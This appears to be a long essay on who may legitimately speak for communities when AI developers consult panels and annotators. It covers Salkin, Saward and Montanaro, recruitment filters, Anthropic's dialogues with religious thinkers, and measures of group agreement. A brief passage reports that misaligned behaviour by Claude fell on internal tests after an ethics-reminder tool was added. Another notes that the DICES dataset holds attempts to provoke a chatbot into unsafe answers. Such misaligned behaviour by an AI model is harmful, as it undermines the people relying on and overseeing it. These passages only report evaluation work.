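Speaking for others can also go wrong when the speaker doesn't claim to consent on their behalf. *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (Alcoff, 1991) asks whether academics' positions give them legitimate authority to express the needs and goals of other people, especially people who are unlike them or less privileged. Later writers associate Alcoff's article with the danger that speakers draw attention to themselves and away from the people they are talking about. For example, a professor could build a career on advising a developer about autism without changing the model's answers.

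Alcoff also sees that refusing to speak for others can abandon them. Some autistic people cannot communicate in speech or in writing. If nobody may speak for them, a developer will hear only from autistic people who can fill in a form, and may conclude that autism is mostly a matter of conversational style. In *Democracy within, justice without*, a study of unelected spokespeople, Salkin (2021) uses people with severe nonverbal autism as an example of a group whose representatives should consult proxies. Parents and carers are imperfect proxies, but they know things about these people's lives that no survey of fluent writers would turn up.

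Other people can speak but would put themselves at serious risk by doing so. A gay Muslim who joined a public panel might lose their family or, in some countries, risk prison. In a 2024 book summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Salkin accepts that an outsider may sometimes speak for a group, for example when members have no access to the discussion, have asked for an outsider, or would face serious harm if they took part.

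### Asking individuals as individuals

Someone persuaded by Juengst might tell developers to stop consulting groups. A developer would instead ask many people what they think, record each answer as one person's judgement, and claim nothing on behalf of Muslims or autistic people. Users would then set their own preferences without needing a council's permission. For example, one Muslim could ask for answers grounded in scripture, and another could ask for answers that don't draw on it.

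If each user chooses for themselves, nobody has to decide who is truly autistic, and a user can ask for direct language without disclosing a diagnosis. No gatekeeper chooses which opinions the developer hears. When an answer affects only the person who asked for it, that person's choice is probably better than any panel's.

But speaking only for oneself is hard. In *Unrepresentative Claims*, Hayat (2022) studied the Yellow Vests, a French protest movement that began in 2018 over fuel taxes and distrusted all representatives, including its own. When Ingrid Levavasseur, a nursing assistant and one of its best-known figures, announced that she was running for the European Parliament, other protesters attacked her so fiercely that she left the movement. Two lists that claimed to represent the Yellow Vests in the European elections won 0.54% and 0.01% of the vote.

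The leaders who lasted tended to deny that they led anyone. Jacline Mouraud, who had founded a political party, said, "I represent only myself." Hayat argues that such denials made leaders look like authentic members of the people, free of any mandate, so protesters and the media could see them as embodying the people. Leaders could present themselves as ordinary citizens, members of a particular group or unique individuals, and the choice affected whom they seemed to stand for.

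An annotator may be treated as speaking for a group without choosing to. Suppose a woman compares two answers about fasting and says only which she prefers. If the dataset lists her as "Muslim, female, 34", a later researcher can average her choices with those of other Muslims and publish the result as what Muslims want. The developer could prevent this by not recording religion, but then it couldn't check whether the majority routinely outvoted Muslim annotators.

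Individual testimony can also represent other people well. Salkin suggests that survivors who joined the Me Too movement described wrongs done to themselves but also came to speak for survivors who could not safely go public. Because so many came forward, they showed how common abuse was. Limiting the group to a few official spokespeople would have weakened that effect.

Even if users can set their own preferences, the developer has to choose a default, because the model must do something before anyone has changed a setting, and many people never will. When a student asks for an essay on autism, for example, the default determines whether the model writes "autistic people" or "people with autism", and whether it calls autism a disorder. A developer that chooses whatever most individuals preferred still has to justify letting the majority decide how the model describes autistic people.

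Other harms come from what the model writes under other people's settings. Suppose thousands of users ask for thrillers and the model makes the villain a Muslim in most of them. Each user may be happy with their story, and no single story does much damage, but together the stories damage Muslims' reputation. A Muslim user who turns on a setting for respectful portrayals changes only the stories the model writes for them.

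People affected by a model may never have used it. A recruiter could ask it to summarise interviews, and it might mark down an autistic candidate for avoiding eye contact. The candidate has no account or settings and may never learn why someone else got the job. Montanaro, in *The democratic legitimacy of 'self-appointed' representatives*, starts from the principle that people who may be affected by a collective decision should have some say in it. By that principle, the candidate has a claim to a say in the recruiter's tool, but someone else would have to make that claim because the candidate isn't there.

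### Claims that people can reject

Several political theorists accept much of the sceptic's description of groups but not the conclusion. Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, argues that representation is a claim someone makes and others can dispute, and that elections are only one way to support it. In his five-part account, a maker presents a subject to an audience as standing for an object, which is related to a referent.

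For example, a developer (the maker) might present an imam (the subject) as standing for devout Muslims who want answers grounded in scripture (the object). The developer offers this selective picture of the world's Muslims (the referent) to users, journalists and Muslims themselves (the audience). By separating the object from the referent, Saward accepts that no spokesperson's picture of a group matches the whole group.

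The same mismatch occurs in groups that aren't defined by a faith or diagnosis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the political theorist Iris Marion Young's point that a Latino representative may speak for straight Latinos at the expense of gay ones. Young thought this problem arises whenever one person represents many. If a spokesperson had to match everyone, no member of parliament could represent a town. The sceptic therefore has to explain why the mismatch disqualifies a panel member but not a politician, and the most likely answer is that voters can remove the politician.

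Saward answers that an audience can always "read back" a claim, turning it against its maker by asking "who are you to tell me what I want?" A claim may silence people by seeming to have spoken for them already, but it also gives them a public identity from which to object. Montanaro, in *Self-Appointed Representation and Self-Determination*, goes further, arguing that a claim can help bring a group into being. Adults who learned late in life that they were autistic may not think of themselves as sharing a complaint about chatbots until one of them makes it publicly. The others can then agree or protest. This answers Juengst's premise that a group must be identifiable beforehand, at least for groups whose members can hear the claim.

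According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Saward's later work treats a claim as provisionally acceptable if there is evidence that the appropriate people accept it under reasonable conditions for judging it. Critics have called this approach a "normative dead end" because, if spokespeople help create what people want, it is unclear why they should answer to those wants. The theorist Lisa Disch replies that one should examine the conditions under which people form their preferences, including who gets to make claims, how claims become public and what chance people have to respond.

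Alignment data does poorly on Disch's questions. A user sees the model's answer but not the imam whose advice shaped it, and Muslims can't reject a claim to represent them that they have never heard. A developer also can't treat a lack of complaints as acceptance, since Salkin warns that oppressed people may be silent because of their oppression. For Saward's reply to justify a panel, the developer would at least have to publish who its advisers were and what it took them to represent.

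In her book, Montanaro asks the more practical question of whether the people a speaker claims to represent also have power over that speaker. In her terms, the people the speaker claims to represent are the "claimed constituency", and those with the power to authorise the speaker and demand accountability are the "authorising constituency". The musician Bono claims to represent Africans affected by poverty and disease, but he looks for authorisation to the more than seven million members of ONE, the organisation he co-founded. If most of these members are not the Africans he claims to represent, his work may still benefit those Africans, but it is not democratic in any recognisable way.

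An autism charity could have the same gap if parents and donors elected its board. Its advice on a model might be excellent, and parents have interests of their own, but autistic adults who disliked the advice could do nothing about it. A developer can check by asking the charity who elects its board and who funds it.

Montanaro also argues for keeping the word "representative". If we regard a charity merely as a private body with opinions, it owes explanations mainly to its members and funders. Calling it a representative reminds it, and the people who listen to it, that it has obligations to those it speaks for. A developer that says it consulted "only individuals" while relying on them for the Muslim view would escape these obligations in the same way.

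People disagree about whether accountability requires the power to remove a representative. Fossheim (2022), in *How can non-elected representatives secure democratic representation?*, reports that the groups she studied mostly thought of unelected representation as continuing interaction with the represented, and did not consider sanctions essential. *Searching for authenticity*, which draws on first-hand accounts from unelected "faith representatives" in English local partnerships, found a similar ideal. These representatives hoped for continuing, substantive consent from their communities but did not always get it. People who hold such positions have an obvious reason to prefer standards that can't be used to remove them, so their approval of a standard doesn't show that it is strict enough.

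### What an unelected panel member would owe

Salkin warns that unelected spokespeople may be, among other things, unauthorised, unaccountable, inaccurate and elitist. They also have outsized influence over how others see the group, which may have nobody else to turn to, and this puts the group at their mercy. But Salkin thinks it is permissible to speak for an oppressed or marginalised group if the speaker fulfils two sets of duties.

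Duties of "democracy within" concern how the speaker treats the people represented. Applied to an autistic member of a developer's panel, they would require roughly the following:

- **Consultation.** The member talks to other autistic people before advising the developer, and to carers of those who can't communicate. Salkin asks for best efforts and not for a majority, because nobody can count a group with vague edges.
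- **Openness to criticism.** The member gives others a way to complain, including a private one for people who hide their diagnosis at work.
- **Transparency.** The member tells other autistic people that the panel exists, what it is discussing and what advice they gave, and does so beforehand if possible.
- **Avoiding reliance on one person.** The member trains and recommends others, even potential rivals, so that the group can do without any particular spokesperson.

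Duties of "justice without" concern what the speaker achieves for the group. There is no fixed list of these duties, because groups suffer different injustices. They govern what a representative says, how, and to whom, as well as who is well placed to speak. The autistic member might have to object to a rule that has the model coach people to hide their autism, even if the developer only wanted comments on tone. The member might also have to refuse an invitation to speak. In Salkin's example, a women's representative may have decisive reason not to address a male supremacist association, even if the speech would persuade it to stop defending rape, because accepting the invitation could express an objectionable regard for the association.

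A speaker can also ask for too little. In Atlanta in 1895, Booker T. Washington told an audience of Black and white Southerners that agitating for social equality was "the extremest folly". W. E. B. Du Bois complained that white people were only too glad to reply, "If that is all you and your race ask, take it". Similarly, if one respected adviser accepts a weak rule about stereotypes, the developer may treat the rule as settled and later critics as unreasonable.

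The two sets of duties can conflict. During the bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, in December 1955, Martin Luther King and colleagues met city officials privately. Salkin imagines that they reached a good provisional deal on seating, but the city wanted an immediate answer, so they had to either accept without consulting the riders or lose the deal. Salkin holds that democracy within the group should normally take priority, because people who are already oppressed should not have to accept a spokesperson who manages their lives for them. She allows exceptions where the group has backed the speaker, where it has other representatives or, rarely, where its need is desperate.

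King had that backing. The organisers had hoped that 60% of Black riders would stay off the buses, and on the first morning nearly all of them did. Salkin says this is far more support than anyone should require, but few advisers to AI companies could show a small fraction of it.

A developer that wants an answer by Friday and a signed confidentiality agreement puts its advisers in much the same position as King in Salkin's example. The advisers can't consult anyone, publish their advice or invite criticism of it. Salkin expects representatives to do only what is feasible, and to explain themselves afterwards if they couldn't beforehand, so an adviser who signs may not be much at fault. But the developer chose the deadline and the secrecy, and it could drop both.

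Even an adviser who fulfils every duty usually can't make commitments on anyone else's behalf. Salkin criticises representatives who act as if they could bind a group that has not authorised them, and thinks that even a group's backing rarely gives them that power. Juengst's objection to group consent therefore still holds for Muslims and autistic people. An adviser may tell a developer what many autistic people have said they want, and press for it, but the developer can't announce on that basis that autistic people have agreed.

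## Who decides who is invited

Before an autistic adviser can consult anyone, a developer has to pick that adviser. By then most autistic people have already dropped out of the process without knowing it existed. Selection works like a series of filters:

1. The developer names the community it wants to hear from.
2. It chooses a partner to find people, such as a charity, a chief or a company that supplies annotators.
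3. The partner circulates the invitation among people it can reach.
4. Some of those people volunteer.
5. Screening turns some volunteers away.
6. Quality control removes some of the people who are left, or some of their answers.

Small biases compound across the filters. Suppose half of a community is poor, and poor members get through each filter at 80% of the rate of everyone else. After six filters their rate is $0.8^6\approx 0.26$ of everyone else's, so they make up only about 21% of the people who remain. Someone who checked only one filter might find 80% tolerable. A quota could bring the poor members' share back to half, but the developer would still be choosing among the poor people whom the partner happened to know and who happened to do well on the screening test.

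### Naming a community and paying someone to find it

*A hunt for the Snark* (Wang, 2023) summarises a study Wang did with Shivani Kapania and Alex Taylor of how machine learning practitioners recruit annotators. The practitioners often used language or location as a proxy for the background they wanted. A developer that wants to know what Muslims think of its model's advice on fasting might, for example, recruit Arabic speakers in Egypt. This would include Coptic Christians and exclude Muslims in Indonesia, which has more Muslims than any Arab country.

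The researchers surveyed 44 practitioners and interviewed 16. Most survey respondents agreed that annotators' diversity affects the quality of a dataset, but few considered it when recruiting, because they prioritized cutting cost and complexity. Teams in new product areas wanted a working product before they worried about who had labelled the data. Others thought their tasks had right answers, so it didn't matter who labelled the data. The few who recruited for diversity had trouble justifying the expense and deciding which social categories were relevant.

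Once a developer hires a vendor, the vendor largely controls who takes part. Most of the practitioners relied on outside platforms, and many knew little about the people who did their work. Privacy law was one reason, and a good one, since a leaked list of gay annotators could seriously harm them in a country that imprisons gay people. But a developer that knows nothing about its annotators can't check whom the vendor left out. If a developer asks for 200 Kenyans and the vendor recruits only students from one campus in Nairobi, the developer may mistake the students' shared opinions for those of Kenyans in general.

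The study came out before ChatGPT, so it can't show how the leading developers now weigh cost against diversity. But they still buy judgements through intermediaries, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.8.

### Chiefs, headmen and advocacy groups

Some communities have their own gatekeepers, who control which members an outsider can reach. Mthembu and Chimbari (2024), in *Community Engagement and Collaboration between Researchers and Community Stakeholders*, describe how this worked in Ingwavuma, a poor rural area of KwaZulu-Natal in South Africa. A research programme on malaria and bilharzia has worked in five villages there since 2014. Each village has an elected headman, or *induna*, who answers to the chiefs, the tribal council and the residents.

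The tribal council for one area had approved the research, but the researchers had not informed every village in it. One induna, or headman, found strangers in a river and asked who had given them permission. They said they were studying bilharzia and admitted they didn't know him or the king. He stopped them and said they should "not just show up and head to the river without first consulting us". The researchers then arranged meetings with all the tribal councils and learned to tell headmen before each visit.

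The induna was doing what a good gatekeeper should. A headman can question a stranger who arrives with sample bottles more easily than residents can, and the stranger will probably still need his goodwill next month. Outsiders also cause misunderstandings that somebody has to sort out. Some of the programme's local research assistants thought the team came from the Department of Health and expected full-time jobs. One said they had imagined becoming millionaires, but the work was part-time and modestly paid.

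The same position lets a headman decide who speaks. The programme's community advisory board formed at early public meetings, but an induna had already appointed additional members. This complicates Musesengwa and Chimbari's account of the wider project, in which the communities chose the boards. The board in Ingwavuma had 12 members: one induna, two community leaders, three school board members, three community caregivers and three ordinary residents. Most therefore already held some position. Seven of the eight research assistants were women and all eight were between 25 and 35, so young women did take part, but their job was largely to collect data.

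Gatekeepers also control what residents hear about the outsiders. A board member told Mthembu and Chimbari that residents would accept or reject the researchers depending on how the board presented them. An induna, or headman, said the board's tasks included explaining the project and reassuring people that it would not harm them, and added, "We always remind them to cooperate." Residents may find it hard to refuse when they hear this from a headman with power over the village.

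Mthembu and Chimbari's evidence can't show how many people the headmen kept out. The two researchers, one of whom led the programme, chose people who were already involved in it for their 34 interviews and four focus groups. A woman whom a headman had passed over, or a rival who disputed his authority, would probably not have been included.

Research in northern Ghana found similar benefits and drawbacks. In *Aligning Community Engagement With Traditional Authority Structures in Global Health Research* (2011), Tindana and colleagues concluded that working through customary institutions limited the disruption that outside researchers caused, but warned that traditional practices alone might not address inequality between men and women. When a chief speaks for a village by custom, going around him may break local law or endanger the people who talk to a stranger. But if a developer works only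 through him, he decides whether women and young people can speak. The developer could ask the chief for permission to enter, and agree to work there only if it can also hold separate meetings that he doesn't attend.

Developers who want isiZulu speakers to compare a model's answers are more likely to reach them through a vendor's recruiter, the administrator of a group chat or the director of a charity than through an induna (headman). These people have much of an induna's power over who takes part, but they usually weren't elected, and no tribal council can call them in to explain their decisions.

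Inviting an advocacy group can still leave a community's worse-off members poorly represented, even though such groups exist to speak for people whom others ignore. For *Affirmative Advocacy* (2007), the political scientist Dara Strolovitch surveyed 286 US organisations that represent women, racial minorities and people on low incomes, and interviewed 40 of their officials. The organisations were less active on issues that affected a disadvantaged part of their constituency than on issues that affected an advantaged part. They tended to put the interests of affluent women before those of poor women, for example, and the interests of minority men before those of minority women.

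Strolovitch studied political advocacy, and her data are about two decades old, but a developer that asks a women's organisation what a model gets wrong may well hear about promotion at work before benefit claims. This is close to what Táíwò calls elite capture, though it can happen without anyone in the organisation acting in bad faith. A developer can partly correct for it by asking the organisation which members it hears from least, then paying a smaller group that works with them.

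### Who volunteers and who passes the test

People can volunteer only if they hear about the opportunity and are able to accept it. A charity that announces a panel in its newsletter reaches its subscribers. If the panel meets on weekday afternoons, people who can't leave work will stay away, and if it requires a confidentiality agreement, so will people who are unwilling to keep their participation from their congregation. The developer has no record that these people are missing, because no one rejected them.

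Developers take back direct control when they screen volunteers. Coyne describes how OpenAI tested candidates to annotate data for InstructGPT in 2022. The researchers compared candidates' judgements with their own and set a "soft" cut-off at 75% agreement. They also scored candidates' written answers to sensitive prompts and asked candidates how well they could identify sensitive speech about different groups.

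An agreement test can reject people for knowing something the researchers don't. Suppose a test contains 20 posts, and six of them use the anti-gay slur affectionately. A gay candidate who disagrees with the researchers about those six and agrees about the other 14 scores 70% and falls below the cut-off. A careless candidate who misjudges four posts scores 80% and passes. The developer loses the candidate who could have explained how the community uses the word.

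The test suited OpenAI, which wanted to extend the researchers' own preferences, but it would not work for learning a community's standards. Coyne finds a minor inconsistency even in InstructGPT, because the researchers selected candidates for agreement but also seemed to want independent knowledge from them when they asked how well they could recognise sensitive speech about different groups.

In a 2022 project, Anthropic's researchers chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, hoping for a "wisdom of the crowd". They did not filter workers by agreement and banned only a few whose work was very poor. This leaves more room for dissent, but it is still a filter, since someone writing in their third language may seem unsophisticated but know a great deal about how a model insults people. The researchers also discussed hard cases with workers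 on Slack, which Coyne thinks diluted the workers' own judgement, perhaps unavoidably. Neither project shows how the two companies select annotators today.

Selection continues during quality control, after annotation has begun. The practitioners in the study that Wang summarises often treated disagreement as a flaw in the guidelines or in the annotator's knowledge or motivation. They regarded objectivity as a skill they could teach, and often had experts resolve disputes. An annotator with an unusual view who passed every earlier filter might therefore be trained to abandon it. Removing annotators at this stage can also change the results considerably. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped inconsistent annotators, many majority verdicts flipped.

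### How an invitation creates a spokesperson

According to Salkin (2021), in *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives*, a developer's invitation can help make someone a community's spokesperson. The developer may think that the person already spoke for the community. On Salkin's account, as on Rehfeld's, people become informal representatives when an audience takes them to be speaking for a group, whether or not the group approves. Salkin adds that they may not want the role or even know they have it.

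Salkin lists four signs that an audience has given someone this role. The audience attributes what the person says to the whole group, treats the person as a credible source about the group, relies on the person to learn what the group wants, or invites the person to stand in for the group when its interests are at stake. In December 1955, four days into the Montgomery bus boycott, the city's mayor asked a Black delegation, "Who is the spokesman?" Everyone looked at Martin Luther King, and the mayor told him to come forward. King had the boycotters' support, but on Salkin's account he would have been a representative in the mayor's eyes even without it.

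Six weeks later the mayor used the same power dishonestly. He met three little-known Black ministers who did not belong to the organisation running the boycott, then announced a settlement. The local newspaper reported that "prominent Negro ministers" had agreed to reserve ten seats at the front of each bus for white passengers and ten at the back for Black ones. The mayor knew that King was the person to negotiate with and was trying to avoid him.

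In 2021 Salkin held that someone becomes a group's representative only if an audience sincerely believes that they speak for the group. On that view, the mayor did not make the ministers representatives himself, though he made it likely that newspaper readers would. In the 2024 book *Speaking for Others*, Salkin drops this requirement and holds that an audience confers the role by treating someone as a spokesperson, whatever it believes. The later version works better for AI companies because outsiders can't tell what a developer's staff privately think about a panel member, but they may be able to find out whom the company invited and how it described them.

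Salkin says the theory describes a power that audiences already have, in reply to the worry that a group should decide for itself who represents it. If a developer changes its model's answers about Sikhs on one Sikh engineer's advice, that engineer has influenced how the model treats Sikhs, even if no one authorised the engineer to speak for them.

People can also become representatives against their will. Salkin imagines Ambor, a student from Jamaica who recently moved to the United States for university. When a seminar turns to growing up Black in America, her 14 white classmates all look at her, though they know where she grew up. Similarly, colleagues at a company might ask a Muslim programmer over lunch whether an answer about the Prophet is acceptable, and the programmer may later find that the answer shipped with "checked with a Muslim" in the notes.

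Because audiences have this power, Salkin thinks they have duties. They should notice when they are treating someone as a spokesperson and ask whether they may. In the 2024 book the test has four conditions:

- It is reasonable to believe that the person knows enough to speak for the group in this setting.
- The person is willing to speak for the group.
- The group has authorised the person, or would do so.
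- There is no presumption against treating the person as a spokesperson, or the audience has good grounds to set it aside.

This presumption arises, for example, when members of a dominant group assume that any member of a subordinated group can speak for the rest. Salkin admits that the conditions are hard to meet. Suppose a developer wants to know how its model should answer questions about turbans at work, and thinks of asking the Sikh engineer. The engineer may know plenty about wearing a turban in a Californian office but little about wearing one in a British prison or on a building site. The developer would also have to ask whether the engineer was agreeing to speak for Sikhs or only to give an opinion.

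The authorisation condition has a weak point, because the developer can satisfy it by deciding that the group *would* have approved. A developer has an interest in concluding this about somebody it already likes. It could test its guess by asking several Sikh organisations whether they would object to the engineer, and whom they would send instead.

Relying on other people's invitations is no safer. Salkin warns that an audience that treats someone as a spokesperson because another audience does may repeat that audience's mistake and keep new voices out. When a scholar advises one AI company, having that role on their CV makes the next company more likely to invite them. After a few invitations, the scholar looks like the obvious choice, even though the community had no part in any of them.

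A developer can avoid some of these duties by, for example, saying only that it asked three Sikh scholars for ideas and making no claim about what Sikhs want. But people become representatives when they are treated as representatives, so the developer would still have those duties if it then used the scholars' answers to settle what Sikhs want.

### Anthropic's conversations with religious thinkers

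Anthropic's 2026 dialogues on how to shape Claude's character show how much control the inviter has. Christopher Olah, one of the company's founders, began contacting religious thinkers in autumn 2025, according to The New York Times' *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026). About 15 guests, all Christians, attended the two-day meeting in late March. The Washington Post's *Can a chatbot have a soul?* (2026) describes them as leaders from Catholic and Protestant churches, universities and business. Anthropic had widened the dialogues to more than 15 groups by May, but it did not publish a list.

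Brian Patrick Green, who according to Scientific American directs technology ethics at a centre at Santa Clara University, was invited through a friend of a friend after Anthropic asked for names. Greg Cootsona, who runs an organisation that advises technology companies on AI and faith, was invited by e-mail. Both are sensible people to ask, and they were easy for a company in San Francisco to find because they already worked on religion and technology. A pastor in rural Mississippi who worries about what a chatbot tells grieving parishioners is much less likely to have a personal connection to the company.

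The company also set the terms of the conversations. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, said that Anthropic first explained its models in plain language and the visitors then gave feedback (Fauria, 2026, *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion*, Associated Press). One participant told the Washington Post that the visitors spent most of their discussion time with the team that studies how Claude works internally.

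The New York Times reports that the company wanted to raise the possibility that AI models are conscious, as well as to learn from moral traditions. Its reporter interviewed 20 thinkers who had been involved. Many had arrived sceptical that models might have feelings, and many left ready to take the question seriously. They may have heard good arguments, but if a company keeps consulting the same people, it will hear more and more from those who have absorbed its framing of the questions, and less from the kind of outsider it first invited.

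Participants have defended the meetings. Sullivan was impressed that the company engaged with religion more rigorously than others she had dealt with, and she compared its culture to that of a good college campus. Green told The Washington Post that some of the Christians had at first wondered whether Anthropic wanted political allies, but all four participants the newspaper interviewed came to believe that it sincerely wanted outside views. Green agreed that the company had blind spots and said, "That's exactly why they want us there." He also rejected the charge of "ethics washing", arguing that religious thinkers would quickly spot faked interest and that the backlash would hurt the company.

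This testimony is good evidence about the atmosphere in the room, but it doesn't show whether the right people were there, since everyone who gave it had been invited. The Oxford ethicist Carissa Véliz doubts that outsiders should put much effort into judging the company's sincerity. She told Scientific American that it may make more sense to look at what such companies do and at their business incentives. Even Green said that participants in his meeting wondered what anyone would do with the information.

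Anthropic says it isn't seeking any one tradition's worldview, and it wants Claude to draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints "with equal depth and rigor". It wants the conversations to provide careful thinking about how good character forms. On this description the visitors are experts, and in Coyne's terms their advice is evidence, which the company can accept or reject. An invitation through a friend undermines such advice much less than it undermines a claim to represent a community.

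In one dialogue session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, the conversation kept returning to the way a mentor can act as an external conscience. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could call mid-task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude used the tool before consequential actions, and misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests, though the company doesn't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from the pause to call the tool. Whether the tool works doesn't depend on whether those scholars represent anyone.

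Anthropic, however, describes the first round of discussions as being "with wisdom traditions" and counts groups rather than people, so readers may reasonably conclude that more than 15 traditions have given their views. And if a scholar's comments shape Claude's constitution, and through it what Claude tells a Hindu about a funeral, the scholar has had a spokesperson's influence, whatever the company intended.

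The anthropologist Webb Keane, whom Fauria interviewed, has the more basic objection that companies risk treating religion as a rule book from which they can extract moral principles. That approach suits religions built around scripture, mainly Judaism, Christianity and Islam. It distorts traditions whose followers don't see them primarily as systems of ethics, and it ignores the "messy, practical, ad hoc" ways in which people live their faith. Someone who sees religion this way will invite theologians and ethicists but not a woman who keeps a household shrine and has never written down a principle, because she won't seem relevant.

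The scholar of religion Tomoko Masuzawa traces the problem to how communities are named. She told Fauria that the people who practised what we call Hinduism and Buddhism did not see them as clearly bounded traditions before European scholars arrived. A company that looks for one person from each world religion is therefore using a list that Western academics drew up. Faiths with central institutions are also easier to approach. Meta, Google and Amazon have all sent representatives to the Vatican, which has a headquarters and an office for doctrine.

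Keane's criticism fits Anthropic less well than it fits a company looking for a weighted average of moral rules. Green told Scientific American that Anthropic knows it can't write a rule for every case and wants to form a character disposed to behave well, which is closer to how many religions think about moral education. But the company came to religion for help with ethics, and it began with Christians. Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar on Meta's Oversight Board, worries that when a model later mixes many traditions together, each will lose what made it distinctive, which inviting more people would not prevent.

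Confidentiality rules make it harder for communities to correct any of this. The New York Times reports that Anthropic brought in dozens of scholars, had many of them sign nondisclosure agreements covering its unpublished research, and required key parts of many conversations to stay private. These terms limit what a rabbi can check with other rabbis, though a company has fair reasons to protect research it hasn't released.

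Anthropic and OpenAI have also met religious bodies that can choose whom to send. Gizmodo lists the New York Board of Rabbis, the Hindu Temple Society of North America, the Sikh Coalition and the Greek Orthodox Archdiocese of America among those at a New York roundtable called the "Faith-AI Covenant". Somebody still decided which organisations to include, and a Hindu society in North America can hardly speak for Hindus in India. But their members at least know where to complain. A company could keep choosing scholars for their ideas about character, and let organisations like these decide whom to send when it wants comments on what its model says about their faiths.

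## What happens to members who disagree

A Sikh organisation that sends a delegate to an AI company speaks for members who dislike its leaders as well as for those who chose them. Most organisations work this way, and outvoted members usually accept it. But if Sikhs are evenly divided over how a model should answer questions about turbans at work, they have no shared view for the delegate to report, and choosing the delegate more fairly would not create one. A developer can find out whether they are divided by asking many Sikhs the same question separately and comparing their answers.

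### Measuring whether a group has a view

Agreement among members doesn't show that a group has a view of its own. Nearly all Sikhs would object to a model that told users to drink bleach, but so would nearly everyone else. If a group has a distinctive view, its members should agree with one another more than they agree with outsiders. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, express this as a ratio, the group association index:

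$$\mathrm{GAI}=\frac{C_I}{C_X}$$

$C_I$ is agreement within the group, and $C_X$ is agreement between members and everyone else. An index near 1 means membership makes little difference. A higher index suggests a group pattern, and a lower one means members agree more with outsiders than with one another.

Suppose four members of a community and four outsiders judge one post, and three of the members but only one of the outsiders call it harmful. The members form six pairs, three of which agree, so $C_I$ is 0.5. There are 16 ways to pair a member with an outsider, and six of those pairs agree, so $C_X$ is 0.375. The index is about 1.33. (Prabhakaran and colleagues mainly use measures that also correct for agreement by chance.)

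An index of 1.33 from eight people could easily arise by chance. To check, researchers keep everyone's answers fixed, shuffle the group labels and recalculate the index many times. In this example, 34 of the 70 possible ways to assign the labels give an index at least as high, so the result is no evidence of a group view.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) suits this test unusually well because 104 Americans judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Most datasets have only three to five raters per item. The table shows Prabhakaran and colleagues' results for six groups of these raters, using Krippendorff's alpha for agreement within a group and a similar measure for agreement with outsiders.

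| Group | Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.262 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.196 |
| All Latine raters | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.139 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.130 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.752 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.540 |

White men had the highest index, but agreement among them was still very low, with an alpha of 0.218. They called conversations safe almost three times as often as unsafe, but they often disagreed about which ones were safe. The low index for Asian women suggests that the label groups together people with quite different views. However, both figures are based on nine people, and only the index for white men stayed significant after a correction for the number of tests.

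The choice of measure can also change which group looks united. Measured by alpha, Latine raters agreed with one another more than any other racial group in DICES. White raters agreed most when Aroyo and colleagues counted the share of raters who gave the most popular answer. This is probably because people who call most things safe will often agree, and alpha discounts agreement that this habit would produce. A developer could therefore find a statistic to support announcing either a "white view" or a "Latine view".

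Agreement also depends on the question, and a community may come close to a common view on a narrow question but have none on a broader one. Prabhakaran and colleagues also analysed offensiveness ratings from 4,309 people in 21 countries. Raters in North America and sub-Saharan Africa agreed among themselves noticeably more than with people elsewhere, with indices of 1.307 and 1.361. The index for the region around India was 1.043, which was not significant. In the study of slurs by Chance and colleagues, annotators of the anti-gay slur reached an alpha of 0.27 on whether a post was derogatory but only 0.07 on what kind of reclaimed use it might be.

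For *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), researchers asked people to label the emotions in posts, some in African American English. Annotators from the community tended to agree with one another more than outsiders did, but the largest gap was only 0.07 on Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance.

### From the group to the member

Two groups can differ on average even when membership does little to predict any one person's view. Suppose 60% of women and 50% of men would flag a post. A developer that assumes every woman would flag it will be wrong about 40% of them. The developer has inferred individuals' behaviour from a group's average, a mistake statisticians call the ecological fallacy.

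Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested how much demographic groups help predict individual annotators' labels. They trained a model on 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 American annotators to predict each annotator's labels on new comments. They then added a component for each annotator's gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people among the groups at random. The model predicted labels no better with the real groups than with the shuffled ones, and neither version significantly beat the model without groups.

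Demographic details were unlikely to improve predictions in this test, because the model had already seen each annotator's other labels. Those labels may already contain the information that age or gender would have added. A developer usually wants to know about members it has never asked, so a better test is whether demographic details help predict the labels of people the model has not seen before.

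*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model predicts people's labels better when given their demographic details. The study used labels from 2,614 people to train a model on five tasks, such as judging how polite or offensive a text was. Adding each annotator's age, gender, race and education improved predictions for people already in the training data, but adding an arbitrary identification number improved them much more. For new people, the demographic details added almost nothing. The improvement for people in the training data came mainly from those with a rare combination of attributes, which let the model identify them individually.

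Other recent results give groups a larger role. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, looked for polarisation, meaning that ratings of a comment cluster around separate peaks. Across four datasets, gender and race consistently explained some of it. They also show that pooling comments can hide a group difference. If women find one comment toxic and men find another toxic, pooling the two makes both groups look equally divided. But in two of the datasets, where each comment had about five annotators, some comments remained polarised however the researchers grouped the annotators. They suspect that a group that would explain the split had too few members among those five to be detected.

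Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, help to reconcile these findings. In two datasets of harmful language, they found no reliable effect of any annotator characteristic by itself, but characteristics mattered in combination with one another or with particular words. For example, there were signs that women rated texts more harshly when the texts contained slurs about prostitution. So a developer has more reason to look for a women's view of those texts than of offensiveness in general.

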